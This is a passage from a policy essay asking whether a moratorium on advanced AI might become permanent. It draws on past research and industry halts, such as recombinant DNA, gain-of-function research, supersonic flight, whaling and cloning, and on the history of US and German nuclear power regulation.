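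Hiring could deepen such a division. If managers prefer applicants who share their own choice to use or avoid AI, each workplace will become more uniform. An AI optimist in publishing might then have to keep quiet or leave, and so might a sceptic at a technology company. Bostrom's worst case would require the norm against AI optimism to spread from fields like publishing to technology companies, where people's salaries depend on the opposite view.

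Moral outrage may also have limits online. Infobae's *De valores a virtudes y deberes* (2026) describes a study of about 1.62 million messages and discussions on Twitter, Reddit and 8chan. Messages with more moral content drew more responses, but among messages of equal moral relevance, those that used more moral vocabulary drew fewer, and engagement peaked at an intermediate level. The study was observational and did not concern AI. It also counted reactions, and people can be afraid to disagree with a message even when hardly anyone shares it.

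Nearly all the experiments on AI concern everyday tools. They measure how people judge a doctor or an office worker who uses AI, which is quite different from judging someone who wants to build superintelligence. A stigma on building superintelligence could become far stronger than the stigma on using a chatbot, because few people would have to give anything up to respect it. The pressure would fall on a small number of companies and researchers, and the public could condemn them while still using the products they had already made. Such a stigma would also be more relevant to Bostrom's fear.

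A law could also create some of the stigma. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes research in which people judged the same act as more immoral once they learned that it was illegal. This held even when the person had broken the law by accident or when the law came from an unelected government. If the same applies to AI, legislators could adopt a moratorium for purely practical reasons, and voters could later come to see the forbidden research as wrong.

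## What happened to past moratoria

Scientists and governments have halted research, trade and whole industries before, and history offers some test of the fear that a pause on AI might never end. Barnett divided past moratoria into those that were soon over and those that hardened into indefinite bans. In the first group he put three halts:

- the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms
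- the pause from 2014 in US funding for gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous
- a partial halt to genetic screening that the FDA ordered in 2013

His second group contained the 1958 moratorium on nuclear weapons tests, human cloning, and germline editing, which changes genes that later generations inherit.

Some of these cases fit badly. In 2013 the FDA told one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports based on customers' DNA until it had shown they were accurate, which looks more like ordinary licensing than a moratorium. The halt to nuclear tests ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. The table compares eight halts, including Barnett's other four.

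| Halt | Start | Stated purpose | Exit condition or expiry date | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (voluntary) | July 1974 | Prevent the spread of dangerous new microbes | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | The scientists themselves | Safety rules replaced it from February 1975, and US officials later relaxed them |
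| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Weigh the risks and benefits | Adoption of a new review policy | The US government | Ended in December 2017; a new suspension began in May 2025 and a funding ban followed in July 2026 |
| New genetically modified (GM) crops in the EU (de facto) | 1998 | Wait for stricter rules on labelling and tracing | New EU rules | National governments and the European Commission | Approvals resumed in 2004, almost all for imports |
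| Growing GM crops in Switzerland | 2005 | Allow time for research and debate | Five years | Parliament or the voters | Parliament has renewed it five times, now until the end of 2030 |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 onwards | Protect children and human dignity | Usually none | National legislatures | Dozens of countries still forbid it |
| Human germline editing for reproduction | 1990s onwards | Protect future children and later generations | Usually none | National legislatures | Most countries with a policy still forbid it |
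| Commercial whaling | Agreed in 1982, in force from 1985–86 | Protect depleted whale stocks | A review by 1990, but no automatic end | Three quarters of the votes in the International Whaling Commission | Still in force, but three countries have hunted commercially outside it |
| US civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Protect people and property from sonic booms | None | The aviation regulator or Congress | Still in force; the regulator proposed a replacement in July 2026 |

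Only the recombinant DNA moratorium clearly ended quickly and stayed ended. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years and later returned in a stricter form. The EU's halt formally ended, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt began. The supersonic ban may be about to end, though it would have looked permanent at almost any time in the past 50 years.

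### How biologists relaxed their own rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to DNA that could multiply in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that bacteria carrying tumour genes might escape and spread from person to person, so Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years a simpler technique let many laboratories do similar work, and Berg's restraint alone could no longer prevent the risk.

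Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group wanted a delay until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the new molecules from spreading, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. No law required scientists to comply, but as far as anyone knows they did.

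About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger, although nobody had yet shown that the experiments were safe. Riskier work would be confined to better-sealed laboratories and to bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the scheme into rules for its grant holders in June 1976.

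For a while, restrictions seemed likely to grow. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months in the summer of 1976, then extended the halt by another three. It also appointed a board of ordinary residents, who heard both sides and recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. The council accepted the recommendation in early 1977. Congress debated several bills that year to regulate the research but passed none.

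Later evidence was reassuring. In 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes. Researchers also tested the original fear directly by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, although the virus itself does so easily. NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

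The moratorium ended before there was much evidence of safety. As that evidence accumulated, NIH relaxed the strict 1976 rules that had replaced the moratorium. It could do this itself after taking advice. If Congress had written the rules into a statute, each relaxation might have needed another vote.

The scientists who called the halt also wanted to do the experiments. This gave them a reason to set a meeting date and look for ways to resume work but also, as critics said at the time, a reason to underrate the danger. They were lucky that they could test the danger fairly safely. A mouse experiment could test whether tumour genes would spread, and a bad result would have harmed some mice. A comparable test of whether people can control a superintelligence might be impossible to run safely.

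### A pause that came back

The gain-of-function dispute began in 2011, when two laboratories made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

A second pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It was to last until officials had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records that NIH removed the pause on 19 December 2017, the same day the health department issued a framework under which experts from several fields would review each risky proposal before any funding decision.

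Officials could easily tell when this exit condition had been met because they only had to finish a process, not show that the research was safe. The framework left some disputes unresolved. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts who welcomed it still wanted to know, for example, how journals should handle dangerous findings.

The Covid-19 pandemic then led to a long argument over whether it had started in a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump issued an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which said the previous administration had supervised this work too loosely. The order called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was complete, as Lathrop GPM's *Trump executive order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research* explained. NIH stopped accepting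 applications for such research two days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The order allowed 120 days for writing the policy, but the White House took more than 14 months. The resulting policy prohibits federal funding instead of pausing it. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), it covers work that could seriously harm society and that risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment. Cobb adds that projects NIH had suspended in June 2025 would stay suspended until agencies finished their guidance, which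 was due by late November 2026.

Being stricter does not by itself make this policy an overshoot. An engineered virus could kill millions of people, and that danger remained when the first pause ended. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the policy is not meant to impede basic research or the development of vaccines and other countermeasures. Whether it does will depend on how agencies interpret it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Researchers who must attest that their work falls outside a vague category may avoid anything close to it.

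### A ban on speed when the problem was noise

An aircraft that flies faster than sound drags a shock wave behind it, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, arranged for military jets to make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States.

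When the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, it acknowledged that the rule could change as technology advanced, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). But it set no date for reviewing the rule and no test that a new aircraft could pass. The rule also limited speed, although the harm came from noise, so it would have banned even a supersonic aircraft quiet enough to disturb no one. This made little practical difference in 1973, when no supersonic airliner was that quiet.

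Aircraft can now fly supersonically without the boom reaching the ground, at least in some conditions. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a shock wave from a high-flying aircraft bends upwards as it enters the warmer air below. If the aircraft is at the right speed and height, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Engineers have known about this effect, called Mach cutoff, for decades, but a pilot needs precise knowledge of the atmosphere to rely on it. The FAA says better modelling and aircraft systems have made it possible to do so. The start-up Boom Supersonic demonstrated the effect with a test aircraft in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

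The FAA now calls its ban "outdated" and "unnecessary", National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports. Its proposed replacement would allow any speed as long as the boom's pressure at ground level doesn't exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, produced about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly twenty times the limit.

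Removing the ban has been slow, even with broad political support. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to modernise its supersonic policies, and in June 2025 Trump ordered it to repeal the ban by 3 December. The FAA missed that deadline. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make the FAA act and sent it to the Senate. The FAA published its proposal in July 2026 and hopes to finish by mid-2027. It must also write noise standards for take-off and landing before airlines can use a new supersonic airliner, and National Law Review expects environmental groups and noise campaigners to object.

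For most of those 53 years, hardly anyone asked for the ban to end. Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, shortly before the rule, because it would have cost too much to run. After Concorde retired in 2003, no airline had a supersonic aircraft. Manufacturers had little reason to spend billions on a quiet one that could not legally cross the United States at full speed. Because nobody was building one, the FAA had little reason to write a noise standard. Companies like Boom, founded in 2014, eventually asked the FAA and Congress to end the ban.

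The ban on supersonic flight was right to keep loud booms away from people's homes, and the proposal would still do so. But the ban went too far once quiet supersonic flight became practical, perhaps a few years ago and perhaps 20, because it prohibited that too. AI rules that limit computing power have a similar weakness. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a limit on it could keep blocking systems after researchers had learned to make them safe.

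### When the reason for a ban changes

Whaling is a better example of a ban whose supporters changed their reasons. By the 1970s whalers had nearly wiped out several species, and scientists could not agree on how many whales were left. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted in 1982 to set every commercial quota to zero. It promised to assess whale stocks and consider new quotas by 1990.

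The International Whaling Commission's scientists produced a deliberately cautious formula for setting quotas. The chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the commission would not act on it. The commission accepted the formula in principle a year later but has never used it to allow a commercial hunt. By then many member governments opposed killing whales at all, whether or not the stocks could sustain it. Because a change needs three quarters of the votes, slightly more than a quarter of the voting members can keep the whaling ban in place.

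Barnett warned that people with other aims might hijack a pause on AI, and pro-whaling governments say much the same happened to the whaling ban. There were also good reasons to keep the ban. Blue whales are still far below their old numbers. Soviet fleets had secretly killed roughly 180,000 whales, so governments could reasonably demand reliable inspection before accepting any quota, and the members never agreed on an inspection system. The ban has probably outlasted its first purpose for the more plentiful minke whales, though, and whether it does more harm than good depends on how bad one thinks it is to kill whales.

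The countries that most wanted to hunt whales found legal ways to avoid the ban on commercial whaling. Norway had formally objected to it and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission, rejoined with a reservation to the ban and resumed hunting in 2006. Japan left the commission in 2019. The ban has lasted partly because countries that opposed it could exempt themselves without overturning it.

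The bans on human cloning still serve their purpose. Dolly the sheep, whose birth was announced in 1997, was the only success from 277 cloned eggs. Cloned animals still often die before or soon after birth, so trying to clone a person would put a child at grave risk. Many people would object to human cloning even if it were safe, but the danger alone justifies the bans for now.

Germline editing is a similar case. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited it for reproduction, five of them with possible exceptions. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Editing can miss its target or change only some of an embryo's cells, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having their embryos tested. These bans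 may last a very long time, but they are not overshoot as long as the reasons for them still hold.

Britain has also made an exception despite moral unease. In 2015 Parliament allowed doctors to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, small structures in cells that carry their own inherited DNA. Families affected by mitochondrial disease had campaigned for the change. A regulator must approve each case, and in 2025 doctors reported that eight children had been born after the procedure.

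### What the halts that ended had in common

In the table's three cases where a halt ended, at least for a time, an authority replaced it with a system for giving permission. Graded precautions replaced Berg's moratorium, case-by-case review replaced the 2014 pause, and new laws on labelling and tracing replaced the EU's halt. Nobody had to prove that the activity was safe, whereas developers would have to do so under an AI pause as Barnett describes it.

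A condition like this works only if those who control the decision accept it. The whaling scientists delivered their formula, but the commission's members still refused to lift the moratorium. The EU's governments got the labelling rules that several of them had demanded in 1999, and approvals of imported crops resumed the year after those rules became law. By then the United States had complained to the World Trade Organization, which later ruled against the EU's delays. A 2015 law, however, let EU members ban cultivation of the crops on their own territory, and more than half did.

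A halt may also continue because nobody has the job of ending it. From 1975 the US government would fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) only if an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the project. The board reported in 1979 that such research could be acceptable. Its mandate ran out in 1980, and no administration appointed another. Without a board to approve projects, federal funding was effectively banned until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Private clinics went ahead anyway, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981.

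A halt can end quickly when one person has the power to lift it. In 1988 the Reagan administration suspended federal funding for transplants of tissue from aborted foetuses, which researchers hoped would help people with Parkinson's disease. An expert panel advised that the research was acceptable, but the next administration extended the halt indefinitely. Bill Clinton lifted it two days after becoming president in 1993, although the moral objections that had sustained it for nearly five years were as strong as before.

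It is hard to tell whether these bans last because of moral opposition or because the banned activity lacks organised supporters. Cloning has strong moral opponents and almost no organised supporters, so either could explain why its bans last. The supersonic ban lasted half a century with little moral feeling behind it, which suggests that a lack of supporters can be enough. Foetal tissue research and mitochondrial donation aroused strong moral objections, but patients wanted them. In these few cases, having a group that wants the activity back seems to matter more to whether a ban lasts than the public's distaste for it.

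### Whether expiry dates help

A sunset clause may do little to end a moratorium. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in 2005. A national research programme concluded in 2012 that the crops posed no particular danger to health or the environment, but parliament has kept renewing the moratorium. If it runs to the end of 2030, it will have lasted 25 years. California passed a five-year moratorium on human cloning in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002, before it expired.

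Security laws have a similar record. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times until they lapsed in 2020.

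Some rules do end on their expiry dates. The US ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because supporters could not get it renewed. From the early 1980s, Congress put a moratorium on most new offshore oil drilling into its yearly spending bills. It renewed the moratorium for more than 25 years, then let it lapse in 2008 after petrol had risen above $4 a gallon. The yearly deadline had made little difference until much of the public wanted the oil.

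A temporary restriction can last nearly as long as a permanent law if a legislature renews it each year in a spending bill. Since 1995 Congress has used spending bills to bar federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and since 2015 it has used them to stop the FDA from considering germline editing. Each restriction expires with the bill that contains it, but legislators who want to remove one must risk a fight over the whole budget. A House subcommittee dropped the germline provision in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks. An expiry date would have more force if renewal required a separate vote, held after an independent body had reported on the evidence.

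Australia banned human cloning in 2002, under a law that required an independent review within three years. In 2006, after the reviewers had reported, parliament voted to let scientists clone embryos for research, because most legislators had come to think that part of the ban was excessive. They kept the ban on cloning babies.

These examples show what can happen, but not how likely it is. Legislators tend to attach expiry dates to rules that are already controversial, so one cannot simply compare laws with and without them. Renewal isn't evidence that a law went too far, since a legislature may re-examine the facts and decide that the danger remains.

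### Guilds that blocked machines

Workers can also block a technology without a formal moratorium. In The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey contrasts Britain's Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century, with China's craft guilds. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The government sent in 12,000 troops, and the conflict ended six years after it began, according to an article on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research. Chinese guilds kept labour-saving machinery out of cotton, silk and other trades until about 1900.

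*Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2018) offers an explanation. A guild that controls an isolated market gains by keeping out a machine that would cut its members' earnings. But if a nearby town adopts the machine and sells cheaper cloth, the guild's members lose customers anyway and have less to gain from resisting. On this theory, England industrialised first because its towns competed more closely with one another than China's did. A version of the model fitted to historical data gets the timing of both countries' industrialisation about right.

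Comparing the two countries is a weak test because they differed in many other ways, including wages and access to coal. Frey himself says China's late industrialisation had many causes. Guilds also needed help from officials. An earlier paper by Desmet and Stephen Parente describes how European guilds blocked new techniques for centuries, then lost their power in the 18th century when governments stopped supporting them. When silk weavers near Guangzhou wrecked a steam-powered mill in 1881, the local magistrate sided with them and closed the other mills. One owner moved his machines to Portuguese-controlled Macau and came back a few years later.

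The guild research offers the best historical evidence that opponents can hold back a valuable technology for generations. It also suggests that opponents of AI would need officials on their side and no competitor nearby to do the same. A profession might manage this within one country, for instance if doctors or lawyers persuaded legislators to reserve certain work for humans. But any country that refused to join a worldwide halt would be a competitor, as neighbouring towns with cheaper cloth were to the guilds.

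### How far these cases apply to AI

Eight moratoria and a handful of other examples are too few to show how often pauses become permanent. They are also the cases people remember, and lasting bans are easier to remember because they are still in force. Suppose ten moratoria begin every year, nine lasting one year and one lasting 50. At any given time, nine short ones and 50 long ones will be in force, so about 85% of existing moratoria will be long ones, even though only 10% of those ever started were.

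Fame can also skew the record in favor of moratoria. Scientists like to retell the story of Asilomar because it reflects well on them. Far fewer people have heard of the ethics board that nobody reappointed, but its lapse may be more typical of how pauses go wrong.

An AI pause would differ most from past moratoria in the pressure to resume. The bans that have lasted longest restricted things that few people could make money from. Nobody has a large business in cloning people, whaling was a shrinking industry by 1982, and airlines had rejected Concorde before the FAA acted. AI companies would lose far more from a long pause, and they already have customers who would miss their products. If moratoria end because a constituency wants them to, an AI pause would begin with a stronger constituency against it than any halt in the table had.

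None of the eight activities promised a decisive military advantage either. Governments thought germ weapons might, and the treaty that has banned them since 1975 is still in force. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, so judging the ban by its legal text alone would have greatly overstated its success.

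## Nuclear power as a precedent

Unlike human cloning and whaling, nuclear power had money, customers and government support, yet no American company started building a reactor for some 30 years after 1979. In his case against an indefinite AI pause, Barnett cited both the United States and Germany as examples of rules strict enough to amount to a ban.

The argument is that frightening accidents led regulators to keep adding safety rules, with no obvious stopping point. Reactors stayed legal but became too expensive to build. Power companies burned coal and gas instead, and the pollution killed far more people than the reactors would have. If that is right, an industry cannot count on its wealth or the usefulness of its product to protect it from a backlash that goes too far.

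### How the rules raised costs

US law limits the radiation dose that workers and the public may receive. For about 50 years, operators have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below those limits. According to the American Institute of Physics, ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose and that no dose is safe. Under this model, reducing even a tiny dose lowers the risk.

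The word "reasonably" is supposed to limit how far plants must reduce radiation doses. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, told designers to add equipment for reducing emissions as long as it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a dose of one rem, a unit of radiation, to one person. A plant would need a filter costing $100,000 a year if it spared the neighbours a total of 200 person-rem in that time ($500 per person-rem), but not if it spared them only 50 ($2,000 per person-rem).

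The engineer Jack Devanney argues that ALARA has no real limit, because whenever reactors become cheaper than coal plants, regulators can call it reasonable to spend the difference on more protection. The 1975 formula is evidence against this, since it doesn't include the price of coal. But inspectors also applied ALARA to daily work, where no formula determined what was reasonable, and Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant quoted in KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, called the result a "moving target".

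ALARA mainly concerns routine exposure, though, and much of the new spending in the 1970s went toward preventing accidents. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). There were good reasons for many of the new rules. Early designers ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor near California's San Andreas fault. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, started a fire that disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment.

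Regulators often applied new rules to plants that were already half built. An engineer can easily plan on paper for a pipe to pass through a beam, but once the beam is in place, someone may have to cut it, strengthen it or redesign the pipes while other crews wait. A large site could employ 5,000 people, so waiting was expensive. The Diablo Canyon plant in California needed thousands of small changes to stop parts from colliding, and each required an engineer's evaluation, a drawing and an approval, which took days or weeks.

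Delay also increased the interest bill, because a reactor earns nothing until it runs. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion in labour and materials, spread evenly over the construction period, and the owner borrows all of it. The table shows the debt on opening day.

| Time to build | Interest at 5% | Interest at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 12 years | $6.6 billion | $10.1 billion |

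In this example the longer schedule alone adds $1.1 billion and the higher interest rate alone adds about $0.8 billion, but together they add more than $4.5 billion. American builders faced both around 1980, so there is no clear way to divide the extra cost between the regulators who caused delays and the central bankers who raised interest rates.

### What the cost studies found

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the study that critics of regulation cite most. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if builders had finished each plant in a night.

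Nuclear construction costs rose much more in the United States than in France or South Korea. In March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Reactors that were under construction at the time and later finished had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and their median construction time was 2.2 times as long. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts the overnight cost at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the accident. France built its main series of reactors in a fairly steady 65 to 90 months each, with only modest cost increases, and in South Korea costs fell. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

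Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, disputed the study's data and conclusion. They argued that leaving out interest makes no sense for projects that can take a decade. The study used a total of €73 billion for France, while they would count €106 billion. The only country with falling costs in the modern era was South Korea, whose figures came from the national power company without an independent audit. They also complained that nobody could check the data, although the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank behind the study, now offers the data for download.

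The critics argue persuasively that costs rose almost everywhere, which suggests that big reactors are hard to build under any regulator. But they accept that Three Mile Island raised American costs, partly through new rules. Including interest in the comparison would probably make the United States look worse, since its plants took longest to build and so accrued the most interest.

Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the study, later made the case against regulators in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. He describes costs rising in two sudden jumps rather than steadily. The first followed a 1971 court ruling that required a full environmental review for every plant. Licensing stopped for about two years, and reactors finished under the revised rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The second followed Three Mile Island, when the NRC suspended licensing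 and then issued hundreds of new requirements. Nordhaus concedes that inflation and a lack of standard designs also raised costs, and that power companies had little reason to economise because they could pass their costs on to customers.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) tries to measure the causes separately. Across 107 American plants, the cost per kilowatt rose by about 115% each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. At that rate, a $1 billion plant would cost about $2.2 billion after one doubling and $4.6 billion after two. Repeating a design did not lower costs. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

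The team then split the cost of one widely used design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally, with the sharpest drop just after Three Mile Island.

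To estimate the role of safety rules, the researchers examined containment buildings, the sealed structures that keep radiation in during an accident. The cost of these buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and about 30% of the increase came from inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. The Institute for Progress applies this 30% to whole plants, which goes beyond what the researchers measured, since the building's direct cost is only 3 or 4% of a plant's total. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the effects of rules on building design and morale, which the researchers counted under other causes. Regulation was probably one of the largest causes of the American increase, but nobody has a reliable figure for its share.

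### Other reasons companies stopped building

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, fast enough to double every decade. Power companies ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell below 3%, a rate at which use takes about 25 years or more to double. Companies had ordered far more plants than they needed, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of all American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

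Some projects were also badly run. A public power agency in Washington state began five reactors at once with little experience of building them. Its cost estimate rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion, it finished only one reactor, and in 1983 it defaulted on about $2 billion of bonds. In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear sites said they lost 11 hours a week waiting for tools and materials, nearly twice the time they spent redoing work. New rules can disrupt deliveries, but managers are usually to blame when tools are missing.

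Cheap gas explains the more recent failures. Between 2007 and 2009, companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors in the United States. Then fracking, a method of extracting gas from shale, cut the price of gas from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012. The NRC went on to license 14 new reactors. Companies built two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and abandoned two more in South Carolina after spending $9 billion. They never seriously began the other ten, even though the regulator had approved them.

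Fewer safety requirements would have made the ten reactors cheaper, but perhaps not cheap enough to compete. Vernon, who writes about energy technology, estimates that even a lightly regulated reactor would need more than $54 per megawatt-hour to break even, and he thinks it would go bankrupt in a competitive market. China, South Korea, India and Russia build reactors for under $3,000 per kilowatt, according to the MIT Climate Portal. But their governments usually provide cheap loans or own the builders, so their success doesn't show what deregulation alone would achieve.

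### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany seems to be the clearest example of a pause that never ended. On 14 March 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium. Within days seven of the oldest reactors were off, and neither they nor an eighth that was already out of service ran again. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off most of its gas supply to Germany.

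Germans had been fighting over nuclear power for more than 35 years by then. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the reactor was never built. The Green Party, which grew partly out of that movement, entered the national parliament in 1983. Three years later, rain carried fallout from Chernobyl onto southern Germany. No company began building a power reactor in West Germany after 1982.

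Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. A 2002 law banned new reactors and gave the existing ones an average life of about 32 years, so the last would have closed in the early 2020s. Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010. After the Fukushima accident a few months later, her moratorium suspended that extension, and the 2011 law restored an end date close to the one the country had already chosen.

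Merkel's three-month moratorium still closed eight reactors at once, some of them years ahead of the old schedule, and led her own party to accept the phase-out. The reviews held during those months found no new danger in Germany. Reactor safety experts judged German plants better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts. A separate ethics commission nevertheless recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and the government followed its advice.

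The German case therefore gives limited support to the fear that a pause will grow into a ban by itself, because an organised movement, a governing party and an earlier law were all in place before the pause began. An AI moratorium would be most likely to become a ban in a country where opponents of AI had already come close to winning.

### What the missing reactors cost

Coal smoke contains fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that this pollution killed about 25 people in Europe per terawatt-hour of coal power, compared with about three for gas and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause roughly 200 more deaths each year, and replacing it with gas would cause about 20 more.

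Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what Germany would have done without the 2011 decision. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they attributed about 1,100 extra deaths a year to the resulting air pollution. In the published version, they put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year and concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the phase-out worthwhile. Germany could have avoided much of this harm by shutting its dirtiest coal plants first and its reactors later.

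In the United States, the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns in 1985 and burned more coal. Edson Severnini found that babies born in the most affected places weighed about 134 grams less on average. Both studies cover reactors that had already been built, so the researchers could see what replaced them.

Nobody can observe what would have replaced coal if companies had built more reactors. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that the world could have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions if nuclear costs had kept falling as they did in the 1960s. But he extended the cost trend of the first, much smaller reactors, which Koomey and colleagues consider nearly irrelevant to modern ones. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen stayed closer to the evidence in 2013, calculating that the reactors that were built had prevented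 about 1.8 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of emissions. Even a modest shortfall in building would therefore have led to many deaths.

The comparison should also include the harm done by the accidents themselves. The two million people living near Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose far below that from a chest X-ray, and long-term studies have found no detectable health effects. Fukushima was much worse. More than 2,000 people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement, and the Japanese government expects to spend more than 23 trillion yen (roughly $150 billion) on the disaster. Rules that prevent one such accident can be worth a lot of money, though probably not if they push a country back to coal.

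### How governments changed course

In 2024 the US Senate voted 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. He wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026).

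The NRC finished the first major rule in October 2026. It lets companies reuse safety data from government test reactors (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). In November the agency set firm deadlines for licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026) and narrowed the role of its independent safety advisers.

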